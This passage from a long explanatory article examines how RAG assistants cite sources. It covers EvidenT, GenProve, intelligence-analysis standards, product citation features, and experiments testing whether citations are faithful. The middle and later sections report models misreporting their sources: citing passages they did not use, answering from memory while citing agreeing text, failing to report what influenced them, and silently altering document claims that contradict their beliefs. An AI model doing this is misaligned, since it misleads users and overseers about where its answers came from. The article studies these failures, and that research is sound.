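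The system would miss the same mistake in a longer passage. One wrong word affects at most five runs, so a passage of 21 words or more would still score above 0.7 and be kept whole. A builder who adopts this method should therefore also require an exact match for every number, date and name. The method also handles similar documents poorly, because the system looks for a better address only when the overlap is zero. If the model copied the termination clause of the backup contract but gave the address of the hosting contract, phrases common to both would probably keep the overlap above zero. The system would then trim the clause or leave it attached to the wrong contract.

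Kabra and colleagues chose to match words rather than meanings because it is faster and they doubt that models trained on general text can judge Bloomberg's specialised documents. Their threshold is a compromise. In tests with the larger of their two models, raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 cut the share of partly unsupported content that got through from 0.6% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of passages the system kept from 91% to 81%. Correcting addresses mattered a good deal, because the first model call gave the wrong address in 24% of cases with the smaller model and 13.5% with the larger one.

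### What the EvidenT results measure

Kabra and colleagues tested the system on about 500 questions from the pilot, using two open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. They compared the system with an ordinary prompt requesting citations and a prompt requiring a citation after every sentence.

| Method | Answers with an invented link (smaller / larger model) | Answers citing at least one document that experts had chosen (smaller / larger model) |
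|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with citations | 31% / 18% | 52% / 73% |
| Citation after every sentence | 54% / 23% | 47% / 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% / 0% | 77% / 93% |

An invented link here is any link to a document that the search did not return. EvidenT removed such links entirely and took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for the conventional system. Asking for more citations can make the problem worse. With the smaller model, requiring a citation after every sentence (middle row) raised the share of answers with an invented link from 31% to 54%, presumably because a model that must cite something will make up a link when it has none.

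The right-hand column, which Kabra and colleagues call "groundedness", measures a much looser property than support. For each question, experts listed one or more documents that would be enough to answer it, and an answer passes if it cites at least one of them. The experts did not try to list every valid document, which would be impractical in a large company, so an answer can cite other documents without penalty. Scoring also does not involve checking individual claims. The hosting answer from the beginning would pass with both its predicted waiver and its invented one, because it cites the contract and the price schedule.

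They also report that 98% to 99% of the ten-word runs in EvidenT's output occur in the cited documents, compared with about 30% for the ordinary prompt. EvidenT's figure is high by design because the system discards text that does not match the documents. It also covers the extracted passages as well as the sentences of the answer. The figure is good evidence that the system copies, but a copied passage can still be irrelevant or out of date.

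The ban on inference is weakest at the last step. The prompt for the second model call includes an instruction not to infer or assume anything, but Kabra and colleagues do not describe checking the finished answer against the passages. The prompt also includes an instruction to summarise related information when the documents do not answer the question directly, which leaves the model some room to draw its own conclusions.

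For the hosting question, the user would get three reliable quotations but would have to work out the fee and the deadline alone. That is a small loss here, but a serious one when the answer depends on ten documents. Kabra and colleagues accept this and do not intend EvidenT for synthesis. A builder could have ordinary code calculate the fee from the extracted figures and show the formula, which would avoid free inference. Quotations can still mislead, though. If the assistant quotes the leaving fee and then the account manager's friendly email, some readers will infer that the fee has been waived.

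Bloomberg's experience suggests that quotations are enough for many everyday questions. More than 200 employees used the system over five months, and their helpfulness ratings were 28% higher, in relative terms, than those for the earlier assistant. Kabra and colleagues warn that other changes, such as better search or a different group of users, may explain part of the rise.

### Labels for individual sentences

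Labelling keeps the sum and the deadline in the answer and shows the reader how to check each sentence, whether by comparing a quotation with its passage or by redoing a calculation. It works best for questions like the one about the hosting contract, where the most useful claims are derived. It requires a fixed set of labels and a way to apply them correctly.

In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose four relations between a sentence and its source. A quotation copies all or part of the source's wording. A compression paraphrases or summarises one or more source sentences. An inference follows logically from one or more source sentences. The fourth category, "others", covers everything else, including sentences that contradict their source. A single sentence can have several sources with different relations. In the hosting answer, the 90-day notice period would be a quotation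 or a compression, and the €24,000 fee would be an inference from two sources.

People find these relations hard to tell apart. Eight graduate students labelled 5,199 English and Chinese sentences, starting from GPT-4o's suggested labels. Zhu and colleagues gave a tenth of the examples to different students and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.60 to 0.74 on which source sentences a statement came from, but 0.49 to 0.62 on how the statement related to them. The students all started from the same suggestions, so people labelling from scratch might agree even less.

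TROVE is a test of tracing finished text back to its sources. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to write the labels along with the answer. A tag after each sentence lists its sources as triples of a document, a sentence in that document and a relation. The tag for the €24,000 fee might contain (source 2, sentence 1, inference) and (source 3, sentence 1, inference). Wei and colleagues keep quotation, compression and inference but drop "others", which they consider too rare and vague to train on.

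Wei and colleagues' training data, ReFInE, consists of long answers to questions about several documents. GPT-4o proposed the tags. Annotators then discarded malformed examples, and three experts checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each sentence of the answer and whether the relation was right. The researchers used 12,540 examples to teach a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the tagged answers. They used another 5,256 for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

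The score, or reward, has two parts:

R = α · R_sim + β · R_prov

The weights α and β set the balance between them. R_sim rewards wording close to a reference answer. For each sentence the model has written, the program finds the reference sentence with the most similar meaning and measures how many words the two share in the same order. R_prov rewards correct tags. For each reference sentence, the program finds the closest sentence the model has written and compares the two sets of triples:

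F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's triples that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference triples that the model found. In both parts, a pair of sentences whose meanings differ too much scores zero. A triple counts as correct only if its document, sentence and relation all match. If the model tagged the €24,000 fee as an inference from source 2 but a quotation from source 3, one of its two triples would be right, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.5.

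Both parts compare the model's answer with a reference answer, not with the documents. Training therefore reinforces any mistake in the reference tags, and a sound sentence with no counterpart in the reference gets no credit. A company that wanted a version for its own contracts would probably need thousands of its own answers with carefully checked tags.

### How well models label their own inferences

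On Wei and colleagues' 4,838 test examples, GenProve reached a provenance F1 of 51 out of 100. GLM-4.5 was the best of the other models at 45, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 43, Qwen3-8B without GenProve's training at 33, and GPT-5 at 18. GenProve had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of answers from the same collection, while the others were given a prompt with one worked example. Nearly all of its gain came from imitation, which alone produced an F1 of 50. Reinforcement learning improved the overall rating more than the F1, raising the score that a language model gave the answers and their tags from 2.6 to 3.1 on a five-point scale.

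When the reward covered only the tags, F1 rose to 60, but the answers' wording moved much further from the references. A builder who optimises only for tags may therefore get sentences that are tagged more accurately but answer the question less well.

Three experts also rated each model's output on 200 of the test questions, from 0 to 5.

| Model | Text of the answer | Quotation tags | Compression tags | Inference tags |
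|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.29 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 4.24 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

All three models wrote good answers and were far better at tagging quotations than inferences. A model scored 0 for any relation that appeared in the reference but that the model never used, so the low inference scores partly reflect conclusions that the models tagged as something else. Such mislabeling is the harmful kind of error for a business, because a reader who sees "quotation" beside the €24,000 fee will assume that the contract contains the figure.

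The ratings also show that GPT-5's F1 of 18 exaggerates its weakness. The experts rated GPT-5's tags 3.17 overall, close to Gemini's 3.23 and not very far below GenProve's 3.83. F1 doesn't count citations of a different sentence that supports the claim equally well, which may account for much of the gap. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, and the newer ones may label better. Locating evidence is no longer the main obstacle. GenProve's F1 was 92 when Wei and colleagues scored only whether it had cited the right documents, ignoring the sentence and the relation.

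The three relations also leave two gaps. First, every factual sentence needs a tag that points to a document, so there is no label for claims from outside the documents. The model has to omit the remark that a move usually takes several weeks or cite a source that does not contain it. A business assistant needs an extra label, such as "general knowledge, not from your documents". Second, the tags don't show whether an inference is sound. The experts removed unsound inferences from the training data, but a live assistant could tag both the €24,000 fee and the predicted waiver as inferences, although only the fee follows from its sources.

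### The intelligence analysts' rule

US intelligence agencies have a rule that addresses this second gap. Congress demanded standards for analysis in 2004, after a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes (McMahon, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, 2024). The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Analytic Standards*, 2015), requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument hinges on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap in the information, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong.

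Under this rule, the assistant could still predict the waiver, but it would have to present the prediction as a judgement. It would have to report separately that the supplier is keen to keep the firm's business, state the assumption that links this to a waiver, and add that the firm owes €24,000 if the assumption is wrong. It would also have to state any important assumptions behind the fee and the deadline.

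The directive also gives a reason not to forbid inference altogether. ODNI instructs analysts to present all judgements that would be useful to their customers, and not to avoid difficult ones in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. A manager deciding whether to leave the hosting contract may want a view on how the supplier is likely to behave, as long as it does not look like a term of the contract.

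McMahon, an intelligence analyst, explains that the rule would require a generative AI tool to cite the original documents, put their exact words in quotation marks, and keep facts apart from characterisations. If a surveillance report records that a suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should give those details before it describes the driving as evasive. If it suggests that the suspect was trying to shake off surveillance, it should cite a source that defines such behaviour. Likewise, the word "keen" in an answer about the hosting contract is the model's characterisation if the email contains only a polite sentence about valuing the partnership.

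McMahon offers a sample prompt for getting the tool to distinguish the information in its library from its assumptions and judgements, but he leaves open whether current tools can do this reliably. The Bloomberg pilot is a reason for caution, since its assistant often failed to follow clear instructions. ODNI has issued standards on how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

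People do not apply the rule consistently either. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems against eight of the directive's criteria. The raters were postgraduates or graduates in the humanities with two hours of training. Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement on total scores using the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.37. Averaging three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Single ratings on the individual criteria, including the one on separating information from judgement, had poor to fair reliability.

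Experienced analysts might do better, and labelling one sentence is simpler than grading a whole report. Even so, a company that has staff review its assistant's labels should not rely on one reviewer; Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three.

### Leaving inference unmarked

One reason to leave prose unmarked is that a tag after every sentence makes an answer tiresome to read. Some work also does not need such tags. The technology site The Decoder reports that, for presentations, summaries and marketing copy, OpenAI advises developers to separate the claims that need sources from the parts the model may write more freely.

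The GenProve ratings show that models are poor at labelling their own inferences, so a separate checker may label them better than the model that wrote the answer. The builder can replace the checker without retraining the assistant, and can run it over thousands of stored answers to measure how often they contain unsupported claims.

The check has to happen before the user sees the answer. In OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting*, the builder decides which pieces of text the model may cite, presents them clearly, tells the model how to cite them, and validates the result before displaying it. The software company Gloo gives developers a more basic signal, a flag that records whether the search contributed anything to the answer. When it did not, the assistant still returns a fluent and complete reply, so Gloo advises developers to label that reply as not drawn from their content,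 or to decline to answer. But the flag applies to the whole answer, so the hosting answer would pass because the search returned four passages.

This policy gives the firm a clean paragraph with the fee and the deadline in it, but no indication of where to look for errors. If the contract counts working days, the 1 April deadline is wrong, and the reader can't tell from the answer that the date was calculated. The checker's mistakes are also invisible. It might delete the €24,000 fee because no passage contains that figure, and the firm would never know that the assistant had worked it out. Or it might let the predicted waiver through, and the prediction would then look as well supported as the clauses around it. The policy is therefore safest when a knowledgeable person will review the text anyway, or when a mistake would do little harm.

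### What current products mark

Commercial products mark sources much better than they mark inference. Anthropic's Claude models have a citation feature that divides an answer into blocks of text, each with or without citations. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the system splits the supplied documents into sentences. The model writes its citations in a standard form, and software converts each one into the exact text cited and its location, such as a page range in a PDF. Because the software takes the text from the document, Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the documents provided. This prevents the invented links that Bloomberg had to filter out. The feature does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence, or that the model used the passage when writing it.

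Whether a block has a citation doesn't reliably show whether it contains an inference. In Anthropic's examples, uncited blocks contain connecting words like "and" or "According to the document", but in the hosting answer, one could also contain the remark about several weeks. The inferred €24,000 fee could carry citations to the same two passages as a quotation would, in the same format.

Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for structured data, for use by other programs, may produce few or no citations. It recommends asking for one line per field, and leaves it to the builder's code to check that each field has a value and a citation. The assistant cannot cite a scanned contract that has no machine-readable text.

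The feature also works with passages from a company's own search system. According to Anthropic's *Search results*, each citation includes the source and title the builder supplied. A builder could put a contract's date and version in the title so readers can see which text the assistant used.

Contextual AI, which sells language models for enterprise RAG, takes a different approach. Its *Introducing the most grounded language model in the world* describes a model that cites its sources as it writes and has a switch to suppress commentary. It describes commentary as conversational and not always strictly grounded, but says it can make a response more helpful. The company's other descriptions of the switch differ slightly. *Disable Commentary* includes analysis in the suppressed material, whereas the company's interface reference defines commentary as containing no verifiable claims. The €24,000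 fee is both analysis and verifiable, so a buyer should test whether it still appears when the switch is on. Turning the switch on comes close to banning inference, while turning it off allows inference without labeling it.

None of these products' documentation describes a label for whether a sentence repeats its source or reasons from it. A builder can partly tell these apart by comparing the numbers, dates and names in each cited sentence with those in the cited passage. In the hosting answer, the 90 days, the 20% and the €240,000 appear in their passages. The €24,000, the 1 April deadline and the year 2023 do not, so the assistant could mark those three sentences as going beyond the source. The comparison would not show that the first two are correct and the third is invented. It would also miss the prediction that the supplier will waive the fee, which contains no figure to compare.

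## Testing whether a citation shows where a statement came from

Readers tend to assume that a cited passage supports the sentence and that the assistant got the sentence from that passage. They can open the passage to check whether it supports the sentence, but this won't tell them whether the assistant used it, because the finished text doesn't show where its words came from. Researchers test this by changing the passages, asking the question again, and seeing what happens to the answer and its citations.

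### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the claim. To be faithful, it must also cite a passage that the system retrieved and that had a causal effect on the claim.

Post-rationalisation means answering first and then attaching a passage that seems to fit. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document that confirms this without having drawn on it, so the citation is correct but not faithful. If it cites a document about Berlin's nightlife instead, the citation is also incorrect. Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the whole answer and then running a second search for documents to cite. Citations that a model writes along with the answer may be faithful,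 but this is not guaranteed.

Ninety days is a common notice period, so a model could write "90 days" about the hosting contract without using the clause. If the search returned both the original clause and the 60-day amendment from the earlier example, a model that recalled 90 and then looked for a match would cite the original clause and ignore the amendment. An employee who opened the citation would find "90 days" and feel reassured, but the match is weak evidence for the answer because the model chose the passage to match it.

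For many purposes, though, correct support is enough. The current clause binds the firm however the model produced its answer, and an employee who has read it needs no further evidence of the notice period. People also state facts from memory and look up a reference afterwards, which is acceptable if the reference is sound. The case for relying on correct support is strongest when one document settles the question, as a contract or price list does. It is weaker when the document is one piece of evidence among several, like the account manager's email, because the model may not have taken the others into account. Correct support also doesn't show whether the assistant will change its answer when the contract changes. Faithfulness therefore matters more to the people who build and test an assistant than to an employee who can read the relevant clause.

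Wallat and colleagues list two properties a faithful citation should have, each of which can serve as a test. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its claim or find another basis for it. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tried the second test in 2024 on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They asked it questions from Natural Questions, took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added the phrase to a different document. Then they asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. They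 had no control to show how often the model would have cited these documents without the added phrase, and they counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main version works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with exactly one citation per sentence.
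2. A program takes the run of four words with the most characters from one sentence and adds it to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite.
3. The model answers again with the same prompt. The program finds the sentence most similar to the original one and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

Researchers asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in the context.

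The control repeats the run without the planted words. The effect of planting is then the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(cites the altered passage | words planted) − P(cites the same passage | no words planted)

In the main version, the second term is zero by design. Without the four words, the context is identical to the original, and because the model always picks its most probable next word, it gives its original answer.

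The control matters a lot when the program plants words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage gives rates of 79% to 90%, but the rate without planting is 100%, because the program chose only passages that the answer had already cited. The high rates therefore don't show that planting caused the citations. Counting only citations attached to the claim in question gives 11% to 20%.

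The table below shows the share of cases in which the planted words drew the citation in the main version. The last three columns show models that other researchers made by further training the same base model.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
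| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The rate was about one in seven on two of the Wikipedia sets and far lower on web text for every model. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan cannot tell which difference matters. A company therefore can't assume any of these rates applies to its contracts or manuals.

The three further-trained models learned to search through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, which changed their citations little. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model on any of the four sets. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, but only the three-point rise on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely. This makes sense because a model that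 cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward if its answer is correct. However, Khan and Bhuyan gave these models fixed passages instead of letting them search, so their citations might differ in normal use.

### Whether the planted words count as a source

Khan and Bhuyan raise an objection to their own test. Once the words are in the altered passage, that passage contains part of the claim, so a model instructed to answer only from the passages might cite it because it is following those instructions. They did not check the cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

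The objection has some merit because four words can contain most of a fact. From the sentence "The contract requires 90 days' written notice", the program would choose "contract requires 90 days'". If it added those words to the account manager's email, the email would become a partial source for the notice period. But "Heath Ledger plays the" breaks off before it names a role, and the text around it is about a cartoon. The model could also cite only one passage, and it chose a fragment over a complete statement, which is a poor choice even if the fragment counts as a partial source.

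The objection weakens the conclusion that the model answered from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and merely attached the wrong number the second time. The planting test shows that matching words can decide which passage gets the citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. A useful follow-up would compare planted phrases that state a fact with equally long phrases that state nothing. If passages with either kind of phrase were cited equally often, the partial-source explanation would fail.

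Evidence from inside a model also suggests that citing can depend on superficial matches. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B each question twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other and measured whether it became more inclined to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence.

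One important signal for citing was a name that appeared in both the question and the document. When asked for the capital of Uganda, the model marked "Uganda" as a name the document also contained, which helped trigger the citation. The model's internal representation of the answer, Kampala, was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that deciding to cite can happen in parallel with answering. Their detailed analysis covers one small model and simple questions with a shared template, so longer business answers may work differently.

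Layout can also affect citations. *CITECHOICE* (2026) converted prose in 113 target documents into bulleted lists without adding, removing or reordering a word, and this shifted citation credit by an estimated 6.7 percentage points. An audit therefore has to keep formatting constant. The shift doesn't prove that the citations were unfaithful, since a list might also make the model use the document more.

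### Changing a fact in the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test where the answer itself came from by changing a fact in the passages and seeing which version the model reports. They call this counterfactual value substitution. A program finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it throughout the passages with a false one. The model then answers the same question again.

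If the model reports the false number that replaced the original in the passages, it used the passages. If it reports the original number, which the passages no longer contain, it used parametric memory. The program discards cases in which the answer contains neither number. It also excludes numbers that appear in the question, because the model could read them there.

A tester could change "90 days" to "75 days" in the hosting contract's clause. An assistant that still answered 90 would be relying on what such contracts usually require. In one of the actual tests, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model still wrote 1977, with three citations. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that date. That answer is false, but it shows that the model used the passages.

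Abbas and colleagues tested six open models on 800 questions from ASQA, a public set of factual questions that call for longer answers.

| Model | Claims from memory | Before correcting the test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | not measured |
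| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 22.3% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with model size. The two smallest models have clearly lower rates than the largest, but the differences between the other sizes are less certain. Something besides size also affects the rate, since the Llama model's rate is about twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

The last column comes from an error in the first version of the test, which changed the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and the model could still read 2016 in the title. The program would then wrongly attribute the answer to memory. Abbas and colleagues discovered this when human reviewers disagreed with the program. The rates fell by roughly half once the researchers also changed the titles and excluded numbers that appeared in the question. A company that copies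 the test should also look for the old value in file names, section headings, summaries and duplicate documents.

The Qwen models also answered from memory more often when the change was larger. When the program moved a date by two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 4.6% of cases and the 14-billion-parameter model in 8.5%. When it moved the date by 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the larger changes partly measure how well a model spots mistakes. The smaller changes are closer to the business problem, where an outdated clause usually looks as plausible as a current one.

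In about a quarter of the largest Qwen model's records, the answer gave the false number from the passages but also included the number the model had learned in training and a warning that the source might be wrong. The next smaller model produced only one such answer. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as using the passages, but the warning would make them more useful to an employee than either number alone.

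If the answer stays the same after the passages are changed, the model answered from memory when its memory and the passages conflicted. It may still have used the passages in the original run, where they agreed with its memory and either could have been enough to produce the number.

The presence of a citation did not show whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

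### Why checkers missed these claims

One possible remedy is a checker, a program or model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested four entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen claim from memory as less supported than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A perfect checker would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.53.

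Abbas and colleagues consider this failure structural. A model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation will pass a test of agreement. This argument is sound for ordinary use. If the model answers "90 days" from memory and cites a clause with the same figure, the citation is correct, and a good support checker should approve it. Even a perfect one could not detect that the answer came from memory instead of the clause.

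But the argument doesn't explain the experiment's result, because the altered passages no longer agreed with the remembered claims. Abbas and colleagues checked the 35 cited claims that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made from memory, and none of the cited passages contained the claimed number. For claims drawn from the passages, 96.5% of the cited passages contained the number. Yet the entailment model gave the remembered claims a higher average support score (0.33) than the claims drawn from the passages (0.21).

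A plain text search for the number would have caught all 35 of those claims and wrongly flagged about 13 of the other 373. The entailment models missed a contradiction that was visible in their input, which is a weakness of the checkers. Stronger checkers might do much better on altered passages, but they still could not show where a claim came from when the passage agrees with it.

### Removing passages instead of changing them

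Other methods, called context attribution, estimate how much each passage contributed to an answer. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the claim. ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula that estimates each passage's share of the effect.

Abbas and colleagues found that neither leave-one-out nor ContextCite was good at identifying claims from memory. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tested it on, using 64 random combinations per claim.

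Redundant documents are one likely reason. If both the price schedule and an old invoice give the annual charge as €240,000, removing one may not change the answer because the other remains. Leave-one-out would then suggest that neither document mattered. Changing the figure in both documents avoids this problem, because the model must then rely on either the changed passages or its memory.

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, use leave-one-out to compare cited documents with influential ones. Their system removes a document, generates a new answer, and calculates an influence score:

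φ = 0.8 Δa + 0.2 Δc

Here Δa measures how much the answer's words changed and Δc how much its list of citations changed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then gives each document one of four labels:

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

Faizan and Alharthi give the example of a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited source had little influence on the output, while seven uncited sources changed it. They call this the citation-influence gap.

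The example is less striking than it looks. The model had ten documents but could cite only two, so any other influential document had to go uncited. The system also sets its threshold low enough to label about half the documents influential, unless that would put the threshold below a minimum score. It counts any change in wording, so a document can look influential when removing it only rephrases the answer. The label "hallucinated citation" is also misleading, because it applies even to a real document that fully supports the claim if removing that document changes the answer little.

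No wider result resolves these doubts. Faizan and Alharthi evaluated 7,405 questions but turned off the influence measurement for the full run because it needs about 11 generations per question. Leave-one-out is therefore better for investigating a few important answers than for labelling every answer an assistant gives.

### When a warning is worth showing

Abbas and colleagues also looked for a signal that could warn readers in a live system. Their best approach compares the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages. In the notation used earlier for the question x and the retrieved text z, one version calculates

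change = log p(v | x, z) − log p(v | x)

where v is the number. If the passages barely change its probability, the model was already confident and may have answered from memory. The best versions of this comparison averaged 0.79 on the same scale as the checkers.

That is well above chance, but ranking claims well on average doesn't guarantee that warnings will be useful. A warning has a cost, because a reader may spend time checking a sound citation. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost c. If a share p of the warnings is right, which is called precision, each warning gains on average

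p · c − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c). Abbas and colleagues reached a best precision of 0.45, with the largest Qwen model.

| Cost of a miss, c | Precision needed | Average gain per warning at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | +0.80 |
| 5 | 0.17 | +1.70 |

If a miss and a false warning are equally harmful, the warnings do more harm than good. At a precision of 0.45, they start to do more good than harm when a miss is about 1.2 times as harmful as a false warning. But the other models' warnings were less precise, and for three of the six, warnings had no net benefit even when a miss was three times as harmful.

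The right value of c depends on the document. If the cited clause is current and supports the claim, failing to detect that the claim came from the model's memory may do no harm. If the answer leaves out an amendment, the firm could miss its notice deadline. Checking a false warning usually takes only the minute needed to open the clause, though people may start to ignore warnings if false ones are frequent.

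The detector's main weakness is that it measures whether the model could produce a number without the passages, not whether it used them to answer. The 7-billion Qwen model could produce 220 of the disputed numbers without any passages, but it answered from memory for only 29 of them and followed the altered passage for the other 191. Of the 205 numbers it could not produce on its own, it gave six from memory. An answer from memory was more than four times as likely when the model could produce the number on its own, which is why the detector works at all. But on the 220 numbers it could produce, the detector's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

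The same difficulty would arise with an assistant for the hosting contract. The detector might flag "90 days" because it is a familiar notice period, even if the model took it from the clause. It would probably not flag the €240,000 charge, which no model could have learned from public text. A live detector also has to find the suspect number in an answer. When Abbas and colleagues had the detector scan every number, its score on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

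### Tests on larger models

Khan and Bhuyan tested models with 7 billion parameters, and Abbas and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion. All were open models answering public questions, while most companies use much larger models on private documents. The increase with model size in the Qwen family suggests that larger models might answer from memory more often, but results from other tests are mixed.

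Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five larger models questions and gave them one false sentence as context for each, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the false information in about 98% to 99% of cases. Two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, accepted it less often, especially Llama on well-known facts. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time.

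This is encouraging for a company whose assistant has such an instruction, at least when one clear passage contains the answer. But when Claude and GPT-5.5 had already answered from memory before seeing the contradicting sentence, they accepted it in only about 85% of cases. An assistant that answers first and searches only when the user objects may therefore keep its first answer despite what it finds. Jeripity Venkata did not test citations.

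Larger models did worse when documents contradicted strong beliefs. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim matched what models believe, then asked models to summarise each one. Summaries reported the claim accurately less often when it contradicted those beliefs. The difference was 7 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 26 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

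The subject matter helps explain why these results differ from Jeripity Venkata's. The largest gaps came from health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, where safety training encourages models to intervene. When the open models answered questions about the documents instead of summarising them, the average gap was 31 points on these topics, 10 on ordinary facts and mathematics, and less than 1 where the models had no firm belief. A private leaving fee belongs in the last group. A staff manual with outdated first-aid advice is riskier, because an assistant might silently correct it. Readers can see some failures, however, because Claude often refused outright to summarise documents on safety topics.

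Another option is to ask the model what it used. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether eleven leading models could report that a user's suggestion had affected their answer. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four attempts when it was absent. Nine of the models reported the influence in only 1% to 31% of such cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but also reported being influenced by 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The best model averaged 66% accuracy across influential and non-influential suggestions, compared with 50% for random guessing.

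Zhou and colleagues had small open models answer with and without a piece of information, then trained them to name it only if it had changed the answer. Training raised accuracy on user suggestions to between 85% and 90%. The training also included retrieved passages. On longer passages from a separate test, the main model's accuracy rose from 66% to between 77% and 84%. They have not tried this on models with more than 14 billion parameters.

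If the model would have written "90 days" without the clause, an assistant can accurately report that the model did not rely on it. An employee could easily take this to mean that the clause does not support the claim, when it does. In a business product, the assistant would need to report separately whether the clause supports the claim and whether it influenced the answer.

Scores with "faithfulness" in their name can cause the same confusion. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports citation faithfulness scores on scientific questions of 0.42 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 for a system that corrects its citations. The paper interprets GPT-5.5's lower score as a sign that the model answered mostly from memory. But the score measures whether the cited text supports the answer, so it could also be low because the model misread or miscited passages that it did use.

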